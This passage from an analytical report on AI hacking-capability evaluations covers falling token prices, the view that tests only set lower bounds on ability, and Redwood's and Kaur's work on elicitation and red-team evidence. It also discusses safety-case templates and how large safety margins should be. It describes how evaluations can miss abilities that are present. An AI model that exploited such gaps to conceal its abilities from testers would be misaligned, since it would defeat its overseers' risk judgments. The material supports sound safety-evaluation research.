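A released model can become more dangerous even if nobody improves its scaffold, because tokens get cheaper. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes token budgets that grow only because hardware and software become more efficient from those that grow faster because the user also spends more money every year. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend benefits only from the efficiency gains.

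A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the price halved every year, the same $85 would buy 200 million tokens after one year. Using the relationship from the worked example, the model's horizon would then grow about 1.6-fold a year. If the price fell tenfold a year, the horizon would grow about 4.5-fold. Leading models' horizons grow faster, almost sixfold a year at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time. Cheaper tokens would therefore give an attacker a worthwhile gain from an old model, but probably a smaller one than switching to a newer model, if one is available.

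This calculation favors the attacker because it assumes that extra tokens keep helping at the same rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports sharply diminishing returns from extra tokens on METR's time horizons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covers. AISI's capture-the-flag results show no plateau at 50 million tokens. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the tasks, since an agent that can check its work benefits more from a long run.

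According to MIRI, a model can partly make up for less training by using more tokens, with about 25 times as much compute at test time replacing a factor of 10 in training compute. At that rate, the 20-fold increase in AISI's token budget is worth about 8.5 times as much training compute. If the rate held for hacking, testing with too small a token budget would have been enough to use up the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. However, MIRI found that larger models gained more per token on long, hard tasks, while smaller ones gained more on easy tasks. Extra tokens therefore help a small model least with the long intrusions that cause the most concern.

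Prices also do not fall automatically for every model, since the developer of a hosted model sets its price and may withdraw the model. For open models, competition among hosting companies and better chips will probably lower the price. In either case, a tester at release should base the budget on what an attacker would pay for a valuable target, which is already much more than $10.

### Whether a test can show that a model lacks an ability

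All of these calculations assume that a test plus a margin can support the claim that a model is below a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart dispute this. They argue that tests establish only lower bounds on ability. A model that completes a task has shown the ability beyond doubt, but when a model fails, nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of it. More training, a new scaffold or an unfamiliar way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. Safeguards therefore have to go beyond the measured ability, but testers cannot be certain how far.

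They add that a model can learn during a task. A model that narrowly fails at each of several component skills may look safe, but it could learn what it lacks from the task material and then complete the whole task. Separate tests of each skill would miss this. Barnett and Thiergart use the Naptime results as their main example of missed ability. The example is weaker than it looks, since Meta barely tried to elicit the model's abilities in its test, but people do publish and rely on weak tests.

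Their view is now widespread. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is commonly accepted that tests give only a lower bound on ability. It argues that the evaluator is a further limit, since nobody can certify a difference they cannot detect. Naptime also provides an example of this, as GPT-4 Turbo's score on the advanced tests doubled when Glazunov and Brand used a better crash detector on the same answers.

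Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers could in principle rule out a misuse danger by being better than any attacker at finding it, because for misuse they have to consider only what people can get out of a model. They doubt that current testers meet this standard, particularly against governments, whose skills are secret. They also say that an attacker with the model's weights is in nearly the same position as the tester.

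In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research builds on this idea, arguing that a tester can stand in for attackers with a team that is larger and more skilled than they are. A hundred full-time specialists would outnumber the lone criminals who might misuse a model, and would probably be more skilled. The team does not have to be better than the whole open-source community, because it can read the same published methods as a lone criminal.

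Redwood says the comparison holds only for a fixed model and the methods of the time, so the developer has to repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. The model also has to stay secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it if a later test goes badly. Redwood thinks no developer could assemble a team to stand in for everyone who might work on an open model for years. If these conditions hold, a safety margin covers the small errors that remain in the team's elicitation.

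This seems a good answer for amateur criminals but a poor one for states, because some of the world's best hackers work for governments, and a testing team cannot show that it is better than people whose methods it has never seen. Barnett and Thiergart note that skilled attackers may not bother with a model that is weaker than they are, but this is less reassuring once a model saves experts a lot of work.

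A test that fails to elicit a behaviour can still be useful evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result should change a tester's mind. Kaur works at a company that sells security testing, and the paper concerns how often a model gives harmful answers. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of attempts, 299 attempts are enough to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. For much rarer behaviour, no practical number of attempts is enough.

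For hacking tests, the more useful part of the paper concerns the quality of the testers. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is not. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

In Kaur's example, a strong team has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, so one failure to find the ability divides the odds of danger by nine. A tester who had thought the chance of danger was 50% should lower it to 10%. If a weak team would find the ability only 20% of the time, with the same q₀, its failure should lower the tester's estimate only from 50% to about 47%. Meta's first test was close to the weak team's case.

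Kaur accepts the strongest version of Barnett and Thiergart's claim, that however many prompts a tester tries, a clean result is almost no evidence that no form of elicitation could get a model to do something. Kaur's reply works only for a stated procedure, a stated class of attacker and a limited period, but developers have to decide on those terms anyway.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, gives developers a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The developer first picks the easiest ways to cause serious harm, such as a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure with the skill of a junior professional. It then chooses tasks that represent each of these, tests the model, and gives evidence that the tasks and the elicitation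 were good enough. The template includes "defeaters", which are stated reasons why the argument might fail.

Goemans and colleagues do not claim to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to watch for new kinds of attack after release and revise the argument when it finds them. They note that the argument for an open model may need more foresight from the start.

Another suggestion comes from a comment on the online essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*. Reinforcement learning probably brings out most of a model's ability on tasks like those it trained on, so a tester could cautiously assume that better elicitation would make the model as good at messier tasks, where success is hard to check, as it is at those. For hacking, the tester would treat the score on capture-the-flag tasks as a rough ceiling for harder-to-check work such as avoiding detection.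 This is a guess about training, and nobody has tested it for hacking.

### The cost of too large a margin

A safety margin can be too large to be useful. In the worked example, a tester who counted the sevenfold gain twice would apply the 20-hour safeguards to any model with a measured horizon above 24 minutes, only slightly more than the 16 minutes AISI reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rule would then cover every leading model and no longer help developers decide which ones needed the most protection.

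A safety margin can also be too large. If the true gap is twofold and the developer assumes sevenfold, the safeguards apply 1.8 doublings too early, or about 8 months at a 4.7-month doubling time. During those months, security teams may lose access along with the attackers. AISI reports that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws.

METR tried to avoid an overly conservative protocol for similar reasons. When a threshold proves too low, a developer will want to replace the tests, and METR warned that the developer would face strong pressure and have many chances to write new ones that give the result it wants. An inflated margin makes developers want to replace the tests sooner. METR proposed that independent experts and, where possible, the public scrutinize any new tests.

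Memorised answers or cheating can also make scores too high before anyone adds a margin. METR's guidelines recommend collecting specific evidence of memorisation before excluding a task on which a model did well, so that a developer can't lower an unwelcome score by guessing that the model had seen the answers.

A margin that is too small can be harder to correct than one that is too large, which is a reason to lean towards a larger margin for some decisions. A developer can relax safeguards on a hosted model within days if later tests show that they were unnecessary, but it cannot take back published weights.

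### Forecasts and later checks

Ideally, a developer would forecast how much a released model will gain and set the margin accordingly. Eli and Joel tried to do this in general terms by estimating how compute-equivalent gains had grown over time. They called their figures very rough and said their work contained a lot of guesswork. They mainly concluded that the existing data could not support a forecast. Most of the hacking evidence appeared later, and it still consists of single before-and-after comparisons. Nobody seems to have measured the same released model every few months with the best methods of the day.

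METR's idea of checking margins in retrospect would supply some of what is missing if developers published their projections. The nine 2024–2026 cases that report gains in percentage points allow a crude version of this check. Adding a 10-point margin to the first score would have covered the gain in two of them, METR's work on GPT-4 and the joint international test. A 30-point margin would have covered five, but not the three re-tests that started from a poor scaffold or no tools, or the retrained privilege-escalation model.

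These counts come from a few published cases that were not chosen to be representative, so they cannot show how often a 30-point margin would be enough for a new model. They suggest that fixing the first test would help more than widening the margin, since no reasonable margin would have covered a gain of 60 points.

A longer record would also supply the figure missing from Kaur's calculation, which is how often a testing team finds an ability that a model really has. Nobody can know this rate in advance. A team's failure to find an ability is good evidence that the model lacks it if outsiders later beat the team's scores on one model in ten, but weak evidence if they do so on half of its models, in which case the team needs a larger margin. The record would still miss some cases, because attackers who get the most out of a model have no reason to publish their scores.
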